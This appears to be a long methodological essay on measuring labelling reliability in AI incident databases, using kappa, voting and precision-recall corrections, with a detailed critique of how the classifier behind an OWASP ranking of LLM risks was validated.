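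*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers who use a model to label data can reach a different conclusion by choosing another model or prompt. Two analyses of the AI Incident Database illustrate how this could affect a ranking. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents. They report that an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) most often found harms to human autonomy, or harms involving toxic content and the way AI represents people.

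Labelling is one possible reason for the difference, but the database had also grown, and Rao and colleagues used a second set of categories as well. Whatever the cause, a reader looking for the most common type of incident would get a different answer from each study. Researchers can reduce this problem by committing to a model and prompt before they see any results, and by publishing the ranking that other reasonable prompts would have produced.

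### When several categories fit

Suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which a politician appears to confess to a crime, and posts it just before an election. The incident is misinformation because the confession is false, and deliberate abuse because the person meant to cause harm. It could also be a cross-modal attack, if the list uses that term for attacks that combine text, sound and images.

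In this invented example, a database contains 30 such deepfakes, along with 50 other cases of misinformation, 45 of deliberate abuse and 25 of cross-modal attacks.

| Rule for the 30 deepfakes | Misinformation | Deliberate abuse | Cross-modal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as misinformation | 80 | 45 | 25 |
| Count as deliberate abuse | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Count as cross-modal attack | 50 | 45 | 55 |
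| Count in full under all three | 80 | 75 | 55 |
| Count one-third under each | 60 | 55 | 35 |

Any of the three categories can come first. Two coders who followed the same rule would agree perfectly, so kappa would be 1 whichever rule they used.

Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a repository of AI risks that people had sorted into seven categories. The model assigned the same category for 83% of the risks. Many of the mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation and failures of the AI system. One entry described the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and bias, and leak private data. GPT-4o labelled it misinformation, while the repository listed it under discrimination and toxicity.

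Rao and colleagues reasonably say that such mismatches are not necessarily errors, but the mismatches can still affect a ranking. If the classifier regularly labels incidents as misinformation where people label them as discrimination, misinformation will move up the list even though each label is defensible.

Categories also overlap when one visible problem can have several causes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies AI failures by the part of the system that went wrong. An invented legal citation is a safety failure if nothing checked the output. An answer from an outdated document index is an integration failure, and a wrong answer that appears after the supplier changed the model without notice is model drift. A news report might describe all three only as a chatbot giving a wrong answer, so the labeller would have to guess the cause.

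### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports one of the highest levels of agreement between labels. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, studied 156 serious failures of a large AI service between April and June 2025. Engineers assigned each failure to one of four causes. The researchers compared the original labels for 31 randomly chosen incidents with a second set and found a kappa of 0.89.

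That is well above the 0.56 between people in the vehicle study by Mengesha and colleagues, but the Microsoft engineers weren't necessarily better labellers. They had internal logs and detailed post-mortem reports about a service they knew well, whereas the vehicle study used public incident reports. Choosing among four technical causes is also a different task from deciding whether an incident matches a narrow question.

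The kappa of 0.89 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The most common cause accounted for about 60% of the 156 incidents, and another accounted for about 20%. If the 31 relabelled cases had a similar mix, chance agreement would be about 0.42, and 29 of the 31 labels would have matched. One more mismatch would have lowered kappa to about 0.83.

Kappa also depends on how often labellers use each label, which varies with the sample. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately drew from full matches, partial matches and non-matches to get enough of each, so kappa would probably have been different in a random sample of the whole database. The Jaccard index from the security taxonomy is not comparable with any of these kappas because it does not correct for chance.

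Comparing a model with an agreed answer also tends to produce a higher figure than comparing two people. Suppose everyone is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the two answers are equally common, and errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64

A model with the same accuracy would match a perfect answer key 90% of the time:

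(0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80

The model would therefore seem better than the people despite being equally accurate. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used the kappa between their two researchers as the standard for the model. For the workplace label, the researchers' kappa was 0.79 and the model scored 0.85 against the agreed answers, which does not establish that the model was more reliable than either researcher.

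### Why agreement is not correctness

Two labellers can agree because they make the same mistake or follow the same poor rule. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in the written summary. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it makes the label depend on the order in which the summary's writer mentioned the causes.

For example, a faulty server might make requests time out. The labelling system counts a faulty server as an infrastructure failure and a timeout as a failure of the inference engine, the software that runs the model. If the summary mentions the timeout first, every labeller will choose the inference engine, and kappa, which measures agreement between labellers, will be perfect even though the server caused the problem. Timeouts made up about 40% of inference engine failures, the largest of the four categories,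 so the order of events in the summaries could have affected the counts.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when labellers can see an existing answer. In the workplace study, the two researchers marked whether they agreed with GPT-5's task labels instead of choosing tasks themselves. Seeing the model's answer first can bias both researchers towards it, raising their agreement with the model and with each other.

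The results from Rao and colleagues are consistent with anchoring. When they compared GPT-4o's categories with labels people had assigned to 50 risks, 84% matched, but when they reviewed the model's categories across their whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because they had also removed duplicates by then and may have accepted any reasonable category. Still, the second figure mostly shows that reviewers found the labels acceptable, not that they would have chosen the same ones.

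### Writing rules for the hard cases

Short definitions leave each labeller to decide difficult cases alone. Berlin and Swanda replaced their short definitions with long documents that set out what a case must contain, what to exclude and how to decide between the remaining possibilities, and that include worked examples. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

Disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 over harassing content fell from 47 to 1.5 per 1,000 conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini improved the most, with its disagreement with Opus 4.6 falling by a factor of 57. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility directed at the AI itself. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in that family, still disagreed with Opus 4.6 more often than the larger models, and it often reacted to harmful words without applying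 the exclusions.

They found gaps in the rules by looking at where models disagreed. An AI system traced each disagreement to an unclear passage and proposed a change, and a person decided whether to accept it. They then tested the revised rules on the same cases to see whether the change had solved the problem without creating others. The final comparisons used separate data, which avoids the weakness in the workplace study.

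For a list of LLM risks, a useful rule might say how to label an incident that fits two categories. If a poisoned software package steals customer data, for example, Supply Chain describes how the attacker got in and Sensitive Information Disclosure describes the damage. The rule could tell labellers to choose the earliest cause that the evidence supports, which is better than choosing the cause that the report mentions first. Labellers would still need an instruction for reports that never establish a cause.

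People may struggle to apply such detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda compared three people with three models from different developers, all using the same documents. The people disagreed among themselves in 301 of 1,000 conversations on whether the user was seeking help with a non-violent crime, compared with 84 for the models. The difference was small for harassment, with 43 disagreements among the people and 38 among the models.

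The researchers examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that people often chose only one category when several applied. For instance, people labelled a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming language without working through the rules.

This suggests that the models followed the documents more closely, but it doesn't show that they were always right. Revising the harassment document raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.65, still well below the maximum of 1. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business. They have not released the documents, so outsiders cannot repeat the test with the same rules.

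Some disagreements should perhaps remain visible. Berlin and Swanda cite other researchers who argue that differences between annotators can carry information and that a majority vote discards it. If half of a group of security specialists call an incident an attack and the other half call it an accident, the incident report may not contain enough evidence to decide, and a rule that forces them to agree would not add any.

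### Using two annotators

Written rules work best when at least two people test them independently. An organiser can do this in four steps:

1. Two people label a small batch using draft rules, without seeing each other's labels or a model's.
2. They compare their answers, discuss the differences and improve the rules.
3. They label a new batch separately, and the organiser calculates kappa from these labels.
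4. A third person, or the two together, settles the remaining disagreements. This is called adjudication.

The organiser should keep the original labels, because the adjudicated ones no longer show how difficult the cases were. Ranganathan and colleagues followed a similar process, in which two people labelled about a fifth of the incidents and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each before the agreement check that gave a kappa of 0.89. Agreement between people can't be measured when there is only one annotator, as in the OWASP gold set.

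A larger second batch gives a more precise result. With 31 incidents, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.89 is roughly plus or minus 0.15. With 300 incidents and the same level of agreement, it would be about plus or minus 0.05.

A random batch of incidents may contain too few from a rare category to measure how well labellers agree on it. If a category makes up 2% of the database, a batch of 100 will contain only about two examples. The organiser can include more, but must then adjust for the extra cases when estimating agreement for the whole database. Publishing agreement for each category also helps, because overall kappa can be high even when labellers rarely agree on one category.

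### Labels for incidents that fit nowhere or fit twice

Labellers need an out-of-scope option. Without one, they must assign every incident to a risk category, and irrelevant incidents will probably end up in the broadest one. For example, if labellers put 200 ordinary software bugs under Supply Chain, a category with 100 genuine cases would appear to have 300.

A report with too little information to classify needs its own label, because the incident might belong in one of the categories. Mengesha and colleagues told their model to choose "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt. They count only full matches in their lower estimate of harm and add the uncertain matches in their upper one. The gap between the two shows how much the estimated harm depends on incomplete reports.

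Where categories overlap, labellers can answer a separate yes-or-no question for each one. The deepfake would get "yes" for misinformation, deliberate abuse and cross-modal attack, and kappa could be calculated for each question. The organiser must still decide how to count the deepfake. Counting it in full under each category shows how many incidents involve each risk, but the category counts will add up to more than the number of incidents. Counting one-third under each keeps the total correct, but fractional counts are harder to interpret.

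A better list of labels can sometimes remove the overlap. In the deepfake example, misinformation describes the effect, deliberate abuse describes the intent, and cross-modal attack describes the technique, so labellers could record the three separately. Berlin and Swanda similarly label a user's harmful intent separately from harmful content in the conversation. If someone requests harassment and the model refuses, the conversation contains harmful intent but no harmful content.

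Labellers also need a rule for what counts as one incident, because incidents can be miscounted even when everyone agrees on the category. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

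### What voting can and cannot fix

Taking the most common answer from several runs makes a model's labels more stable, but it reinforces the model's usual answer whether or not that answer is correct. If a model choosing between two labels gives the right one in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time. If it gives the right one in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right 22% of the time.

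Combining different models can correct some of these mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each choose the right one of two labels 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.42 ≈ 0.84

If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 84%. If all three make their mistakes on the same incidents, accuracy stays at 75%. If their errors are independent for half of the incidents and identical for the other half, accuracy is about 80%.

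Unanimous answers are also harder to interpret when errors coincide. In this example, a unanimous label is right 96% of the time if errors are independent, but only 75% of the time if they are identical, because every label is then unanimous, including the wrong ones.

A longer list of categories can make voting more effective. If three independent classifiers choose among 20 categories and spread their errors evenly among the wrong ones, two of them will rarely pick the same wrong label. The majority will be right for 84% of incidents and wrong for about 1%. The other 15% will have no majority, and a person can review them. But classifiers tend to confuse similar categories. If all three confuse Supply Chain with Data and Model Poisoning, the result will be closer to the two-way example.

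Models from different developers are less likely to share errors than models from the same family. Berlin and Swanda cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models favour their own writing when they evaluate text. They also cite Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that a panel of models from different families outperformed any single model. Berlin and Swanda therefore don't treat agreement within one family as evidence that a definition is clear.

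Models from different developers can still make the same errors, because they may have learned from similar text and are given the same incident report. If the report wrongly attributes an incident to a software supplier, three models could easily repeat the mistake. A single misleading figure may likewise have misled both models in Lorenz and Fritz's test of simulated experts.

An organiser can measure shared errors with a gold set, a sample of incidents whose correct labels have already been established. If two models each mislabel 25% of incidents and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 6 of every 100 incidents (0.25 × 0.25). If both are wrong on 20 of every 100, they share most of their errors, and the second model adds little.

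Reviewing only the incidents on which models disagree would miss these shared mistakes, so people should also label a random sample of the incidents on which models agree, without seeing the models' labels.

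## How accurate was the classifier behind the OWASP ranking, and did its errors change the order?

The labels behind the OWASP incident counts were correct about nine times in ten for the clearest categories and about one time in eight for the worst. Lambros and Wilson tested four other language models and concluded that a better classifier would not have changed the order. They found no improvement, but their test was too imprecise to rule one out, and it relied on one person's labels as the correct answers.

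### How the incidents got their labels

Of the 7,714 incidents in the collection, 1,075 (14%) never received a usable label. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the classifiers kept only the records with enough detail to sort. If reports of some risks are vague more often, those risks would be undercounted more than others, even if every label were correct.

Lambros and Wilson sorted the remaining incidents by whether all three labelling models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) gave the same label, two did, or all three differed, and used this level of agreement as a measure of confidence. They don't explain in their article how an incident got its label when all three models differed.

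### Precision in each category

To estimate precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand and combined the results with those from their gold set. Four categories came out below 50%:

| Category | Precision | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 93% | – |
| Supply Chain | 93% | – |
| Cross-Modal Safety Bypass | 44% | A deepfake that gets past a filter also fits two other categories |
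| Compositional Fine-tuning Alignment Subversion | 33% | Only one label was available to check |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 31% | Attackers often expose hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 13% | The classifier confuses it with data poisoning and general data problems |

The other 14 categories fall between 50% and 93%.

Differences in precision can reverse the order of two categories. Suppose a classifier puts 300 incidents in one category with 13% precision and 100 in another with 93% precision. The first category looks three times as large, but it contains only 39 genuine cases, compared with 93 in the second. If precision were the same in every category, the incidents wrongly included would not affect the order.

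Some of the percentages are very uncertain. The calculation starts by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which leads to a simple formula for the estimate:

estimated precision = (correct labels + 1) / (checked labels + 2)

One incorrect label out of one gives an estimate of 1/3, matching the 33% in the table. One correct label would have given 67%. Lambros and Wilson report a 90% interval from 3% to 78% for this category and say that readers can learn almost nothing from the estimate.

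High figures can also come from few checks. The 323 hand checks average about 16 per category. If a category had 12 checked labels and all were correct, the estimate would be 13/14, or 93%, with a 90% interval from about 79% to nearly 100%. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many labels each one is based on.

All 323 hand checks used vulnerability records, so the precision of the labels on the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies, is unknown. This matters most for Misinformation, which comes second in the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson attribute its high position to the many deepfake and disinformation cases in AIAAIC, and warn that its rank depends on labels whose precision they did not measure.

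A classifier with high precision can also miss many cases. Prompt Injection ranks only 12th by incidents, even though 93% of its labels are correct. OWASP attributes the low rank to strong defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the classifier could also have put some prompt injections in other categories. For example, if an attacker uses prompt injection to steal customer records, the report may look like a case of Sensitive Information Disclosure. Precision cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers only incidents that the classifier labelled as Prompt Injection.

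### One person's answer key

The answer key is the gold set of 1,200 incidents, which one reviewer labelled before and again after seeing the three models' votes.

| | Same as the models' consensus | Different from the models' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first label | about 300 | about 900 |
| Reviewer's final label | 647 | 553 |

Lambros and Wilson report the 553 final disagreements and a disagreement rate of 0.75 for the reviewer's first labels. If both figures cover all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models on 900 and later switched to the models' label at least 347 times (900 − 553). The reviewer had therefore first chosen a different label in more than half of the 647 cases where the answer key agrees with the models.

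Many of these switches may have been improvements, because a model's answer could point to a detail the reviewer had missed or to a more careful reading of a category's definition. Others may have happened because the reviewer anchored on the models' answers. The final labels don't show which switches were improvements.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which labels are treated as correct. The models' consensus matched the final labels 54% of the time and the reviewer's first labels 25% of the time. Neither figure necessarily applies to the whole collection, because the gold set has a different mix of categories and may contain harder cases.

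Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the disagreement rates are high, but attribute them to ambiguous categories rather than a broken process. They call the use of a single reviewer the study's central limitation and say that a second, independent reviewer would strengthen the study. Ambiguity is a plausible explanation, since careful labellers in other studies also disagreed about incidents. But if the categories are ambiguous, the answer key is also less certain, because another careful reviewer could have produced a different one.

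The public repository stores the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final label separately, so other researchers could repeat the tests using the first labels as the correct answers. If the results barely changed, the reviewer having seen the models' votes would be much less of a concern.

### A check on 46 other incidents

Lambros and Wilson also tried the labelling on 46 incidents from outside their collection. These came from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which studies AI systems that act through tools and had selected the incidents independently. Labelling them with the same 20 categories reproduced 12 of the 46 existing assignments (26%).

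That is better than choosing at random from 20 categories, which would match about 5% of the time. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 40%. Even at the top of this range, most labels would not match.

Lambros and Wilson call the result modest and describe it as corroboration, not proof. Even "corroboration" seems generous for a check in which about three labels in four differed. The error rate in the main collection could be lower, because incidents involving AI agents are probably harder to place in these categories than ordinary software flaws, and some of the original labels may have been mistaken. It would be useful for two people to label the 46 incidents independently and see how often they agree.

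### Did the classifier use the out-of-scope label?

Lambros and Wilson give two accounts of how incidents that fit none of the categories were labelled, and the two cannot both be true of the same set of labels. They write in the data description that the three models' consensus places 2,394 incidents out of scope, but in the description of the robustness test that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never uses that label and assigns every incident to a risk.

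The most likely explanation is that there are two sets of labels. According to the description of the repository, one file contains a label for each of the 6,639 incidents, along with the classifier's confidence and reasoning, and another contains the three models' votes. The robustness test also compares the existing classifier with "the ensemble", which suggests they are different systems. The ranking may therefore come from a classifier that had no working out-of-scope label, and the 2,394 figure from the three-model vote.

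But elsewhere they describe their classifier as an ensemble of three voting models. If the ranking came from a different classifier, the article never identifies it, and readers cannot be sure which classifier the precision figures describe. Comparing the two files should settle this.

About 38% of the incidents in the gold set belong in no category. A classifier that never uses the out-of-scope label gets all of these wrong, so it can label at most 62% of the gold set correctly. If the whole collection has a similar mix, the category counts include about 2,500 irrelevant incidents.

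Lambros and Wilson found that the classifier put too many incidents in Sensitive Information Disclosure, Misinformation and Cross-Modal Safety Bypass. These extra incidents can distort the ranking because they are not spread in proportion to each category's genuine cases. The first two categories are near the top of the incident ranking, so their positions depend on how well the later statistical correction removes the excess.

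The count for Weaponized LLM Abuse also looks suspicious. Lambros and Wilson attribute its 863 incidents to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But AIAAIC, their source for such cases, supplies only 342 labelled incidents. If 863 is a count of labelled incidents, at least 521 must come from the vulnerability databases, which mainly describe software flaws. Some of these may be genuine abuse, but forcing irrelevant records into the category could also produce such a high count.

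### Four models against the existing classifier

To find out whether a better classifier would change the ranking, Lambros and Wilson had four language models relabel the evaluation incidents. They decided in advance that a model would count as better only if it had higher balanced accuracy than the existing classifier and passed a significance test, so that they could not later choose whichever measure gave the most convenient result.

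Balanced accuracy gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 incidents involve risk A and 10 involve risk B. A classifier that labels every incident "A" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the average of its accuracy on A cases (100%) and on B cases (0%).

| Classifier | Year of its technical report or model card | Also voted on the original incidents? | Balanced accuracy |
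|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | – | – | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 2024 | Yes | 0.744 |
| Qwen 235B | 2025 | Yes | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | Yes | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | No | 0.691 |

No model beat the existing classifier. Under the rule that Lambros and Wilson had set, the ranking therefore stood.

This result is less informative than it appears because three of the four models share names with the models that voted on the original incidents. If the existing classifier is their combined vote, the test mostly compares that vote with the individual models behind it, and a majority vote often outperforms individual voters. The test would then provide little evidence about a classifier that works differently.

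The comparison is fairer if the existing classifier is a separate system. But the reviewer finalised the answer key after seeing votes from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, which could have favoured those three. Mistral Large, whose votes the reviewer did not see, scored lowest. The other three may have scored higher because of this advantage, or Mistral Large may be worse at the task.

All four models were also fairly old by the time OWASP published its list in August 2026. Berlin and Swanda, for example, used the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in their 2026 labelling study. The test therefore cannot show whether the strongest models available in 2026 would have improved the ranking.

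### What does a balanced accuracy of 0.863 mean?

Lambros and Wilson say that balanced accuracy runs from about 0.5, for chance, to 1, which is correct when there are two labels. With 20 categories, chance is 0.05, because a classifier that always chose the same category would find every case in that category and none in the other 19, for an average of 1/20.

The 0.5 may be a slip copied from the two-label definition, but it would make sense if they scored each category as a separate yes-or-no question and then averaged the results. Each category's score would be the average of the share of its incidents that the classifier finds and the share of other incidents that it correctly leaves out. Random guessing among 20 categories would find 5% of a category's incidents and leave out 95% of the others, which averages to 0.5.

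The meaning of 0.863 depends on which version was used. If it is the average recall over 20 categories, the classifier finds about 86% of the cases in a typical category. If it comes from separate yes-or-no questions for each category, and the classifier correctly excludes 97% of the incidents that don't belong, then the classifier finds only about 76% of the cases.

The test cannot have been only a yes-or-no question about whether an incident is in scope, because a classifier that always answers "yes" would then have scored exactly 0.5, not 0.863.

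Balanced accuracy can also hide the effect of the missing out-of-scope label. Suppose the score averages recall over 21 labels, the 20 categories plus "out of scope". In this invented example, 38 of 100 incidents are out of scope:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in each of the 20 categories | 90% | 75% |
| Recall for out-of-scope incidents | 0% | 49% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.74 |
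| Incidents labelled correctly, out of 100 | 56 | 65 |

Classifier A has the higher balanced accuracy even though B labels more incidents correctly, because out-of-scope incidents make up 38% of the sample but only 1/21 of the score. The balanced accuracy figures in this example are close to those of the existing classifier and Llama 405B, and Lambros and Wilson report an out-of-scope recall of 0.49 for one of the newer models. The recall figures for the 20 categories are invented, so the example does not prove that any tested model was better overall, but it does show why a lower balanced accuracy isn't enough to rule that out.

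Balanced accuracy is still a reasonable way to compare classifiers across rare and common risks. The results would be easier to interpret if they also included recall for each category, plain accuracy and the exact formula for balanced accuracy. The repository contains the four models' individual predictions, so other researchers can calculate recall and plain accuracy themselves.

### Did the order change?

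A classifier can mislabel many incidents and still rank the categories correctly, because the order depends only on the categories' relative counts. Lambros and Wilson therefore also compared each classifier's ranking with the gold set's.

They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is:

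correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences / [n × (n² − 1)]

The existing classifier's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.918 with the gold set's. If the comparison covered all 20 categories, the squared rank differences add up to about 109, so a typical category was about 2.3 places from its position in the gold set (the square root of 109/20).

That is good evidence that the classifier separates common risks from rare ones, but weaker evidence for exact positions in a top ten. Swapping the 5th and 8th categories in an otherwise perfect list of 20 would still give a correlation of 0.986.

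The classifier's agreement with the gold set rose to 0.971 when Lambros and Wilson adjusted the gold set to match the mix of categories in the whole collection. A typical category would then be about 1.4 places off in the ranking. But nobody has labelled the whole collection by hand, so the mix they used presumably depends on machine labels, and errors in those labels could make the agreement look better than it is.

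Lambros and Wilson also used the gold set twice, first to estimate the classifier's error rates and then as the truth against which they judged the ranking. If they had already used those error rates to adjust the ranking they tested, some of its agreement with the gold set would come from the adjustment itself. They call the comparison "held-out", which normally means that the test data played no part in the calibration, but they do not explain how they kept the two uses apart.

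They did guard against this in a related test by using cross-validation, which tests a method on incidents that weren't used to set its corrections. They compared how accurately the ensemble and the existing classifier estimated each category's size after correction, and found no clear difference.

### Finding no difference does not prove there is none

The other classifiers' rankings matched the gold set about as well as the existing one did. Lambros and Wilson resampled the incidents to estimate how much each difference could vary by chance:

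| Compared with the existing classifier | Change in correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | +0.001 | −0.047 to +0.055 |
| Ensemble | +0.009 | −0.032 to +0.050 |
| Mistral Large | −0.012 | −0.053 to +0.028 |

Every interval includes zero, so the test did not show that any of these classifiers produced a better or worse ranking. But the intervals also include differences large enough to matter. An increase of 0.050 would raise the correlation from 0.918 to 0.968 and reduce the typical error from about 2.3 places to 1.5.

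Showing that two classifiers are equally good requires an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how large a difference would matter and then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. With a limit of ±0.05, Llama 405B would fail because its interval extends to +0.055. After adjustment for the mix of categories, the interval for the best alternative runs from −0.025 to +0.024, which would pass. This gives some support for equivalence if the adjustment is sound and a difference of 0.05 is small enough to ignore. Lambros and Wilson do not report setting such a limit in advance.

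They argue that a hidden improvement is unlikely because the median difference across the resamples was exactly zero. That median makes "no improvement" a reasonable best guess, but the width of the interval determines how large an improvement could still be. Every resample also uses the same answer key, so resampling cannot reveal the reviewer's mistakes.

The same evidence partly addresses the concern about out-of-scope incidents. Lambros and Wilson point out that misfiled incidents were already included when the existing classifier's ranking reached a correlation of 0.918. If those incidents had badly distorted the order in the gold set, the correlation would have been lower. This argument is reasonable for the overall order, but a few categories could still be several places too high, and the gold set may not represent the whole collection.

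### Could this test support the expert vote?

Lambros and Wilson write in their abstract that "the expert ranking is nonetheless robust" and cite the four-model test as evidence. But the expert vote doesn't use the incident labels, so changing the labels cannot change the vote. The four models would have received the same balanced accuracy scores however the experts had ranked the risks.

Classifier errors can affect the final ranking only through the incident counts, which have one quarter of the weight. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses has the lowest precision, but the vote alone determines its position, as it does for Data and Model Poisoning and Unbounded Consumption. Better labels for these three would hardly change where they rank, although their incident rates still help set the scale for comparing the other risks.

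Lambros and Wilson conclude from their test with the narrower claim that the ranking is robust to the choice of classifier. The evidence supports this for the broad incident order and the models they tested. It does not show that the experts are right, and Lambros argues that the incident record isn't a reliable way to judge them. In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), he attributes the weak agreement between the vote and the incidents to the categories, not the experts.

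He argues that a CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, whereas prompt injection often has no version to identify and no patch to release, and the supplier may not agree that anything is broken. Many cases would therefore never enter a vulnerability database, so even a perfect classifier would miss them.

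## How are incident counts corrected for labelling errors?

A category's labelled count is too high by the number of incidents that belong elsewhere and too low by the number that the classifier missed. An analyst who knows the classifier's precision and recall can correct both errors. Multiplying the labelled count by precision leaves only the genuine incidents that the classifier found. Dividing by recall then scales this number up to include the ones it missed:

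true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If a classifier with 13% precision and 50% recall for a category assigns 400 incidents to it, 400 × 0.13 = 52 of them belong there. These are half of the incidents in the collection that belong in the category, so the true count is 52 / 0.50 = 104.

The correction can reverse a whole ranking, as in this invented example:

| Category | Labelled count | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
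|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 13% | 50% | 104 |
| B | 150 | 90% | 60% | 225 |
| C | 120 | 90% | 30% | 360 |

Category A has the most labels because the classifier often adds incidents that don't belong there. Category C has the fewest because the classifier misses 70% of its cases. If the ratio of precision to recall were the same in every category, even a poor classifier would rank the categories in the right order.

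### How many labels should people check?

Precision and recall are estimated from samples. If a reviewer checks 16 of category A's 400 labels and finds 2 correct, the estimated precision is 12.5%, but the 95% interval is about 3.5% to 36%. If recall is 50%, the true count could be from 28 to 288. Category B's 225 is within that range, so 16 checks are too few to show that B is larger than A.

The number of checks needed depends on the precision and on how far apart the true counts are. For two categories with the same precision, and with recall known exactly, a standard approximation for 80% power is:

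checks per category ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − precision) / precision] / (ln ratio)²

Here "ratio" is the larger true count divided by the smaller, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Ratio of true counts | 90% precision | 50% precision | 13% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 30 | 33 | 220 |
| 1.5 | under 30 | 96 | 640 |
| 1.2 | 53 | 470 | 3,200 |

About 100 checks per category are enough to distinguish counts that differ by half, as long as precision is at least 50%. The OWASP analysis averaged about 16 checks per category. When precision is very low, the simplest solution is to check every label in the category, which leaves no sampling error in its precision.

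Recall is harder to measure because the reviewer has to find genuine incidents that the classifier missed. About 62% of the 1,200 incidents in the OWASP gold set belong to one of the 20 categories, an average of 37 each. With 37 genuine incidents and a recall of 50%, the 95% interval for recall is about 34% to 66%. The 52 genuine incidents that the classifier found in category A would then imply a true count between 79 and 153, even if precision were known exactly.

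A random sample would need 3,700 incidents to provide 37 examples of a category that makes up 1% of the collection. Organisers can instead sample more heavily where they expect to find cases and then weight the results, so that an incident with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, uses this kind of weighting. It also points out that a sample from one part of a collection measures error rates only for that part. If the records were selected by keyword search, recall measured on them does not account for cases that the search missed.

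### Why precision changes from one source to another

Precision depends on how common a category is as well as on how good the classifier is. In this example, the classifier finds 80% of genuine incidents in both sources and wrongly adds 5% of the others.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine cases of the category | 200 | 20 |
| Genuine cases found | 160 | 16 |
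| Other incidents wrongly added | 40 | 49 |
| Labelled count | 200 | 65 |
| Precision | 80% | 25% |

An analyst who measured precision on the first source and applied it to the second would get 65 × 0.80 / 0.80 = 65 incidents, more than three times the true 20. The OWASP hand checks covered only vulnerability records, so Lambros and Wilson treated precision as unknown for the AI-harm reports from AIAAIC. If every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the 90% interval for precision runs from 5% to 95%, so 100 labels could include anywhere from 5 to 95 genuine incidents.

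Error rates within each true category carry over better, because they do not depend on how many incidents the category has. A confusion matrix lists these rates. The percentages here are invented, and each row adds up to 100%:

| True category | Labelled Supply Chain | Labelled Data and Model Poisoning | Labelled out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 40% | 50% | 10% |
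| Out of scope | 20% | 4% | 76% |

If the classifier labels 190 incidents Supply Chain, 95 Data and Model Poisoning and 215 out of scope, the true counts S, P and O must satisfy three equations:

190 = 0.80 S + 0.40 P + 0.20 O

95 = 0.10 S + 0.50 P + 0.04 O

215 = 0.10 S + 0.10 P + 0.76 O

The solution is S = 100, P = 150 and O = 250. Supply Chain is a third smaller than Data and Model Poisoning, although it had looked twice as large.

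With more categories, a computer solves the equations the same way, but estimating the matrix takes far more data. Twenty categories and an out-of-scope label have 21 × 20 = 420 separate error rates. A gold set of 1,200 incidents provides fewer than three per rate, so many estimates would be zero or depend on a single case. One compromise is to estimate the full matrix only for small groups of categories that the classifier often confuses.

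The method also fails if a classifier never uses the out-of-scope label, as Lambros and Wilson report for theirs. The third equation becomes 0 = 0, which leaves two equations for three unknowns, so the analyst has to estimate the number of out-of-scope incidents from another source. The gold set's out-of-scope share, 38%, could be used only if the gold set has the same mix of incidents as the whole collection.

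### The model behind the OWASP incident ranking

Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian version of the basic correction. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and uses the data to narrow it to a posterior.

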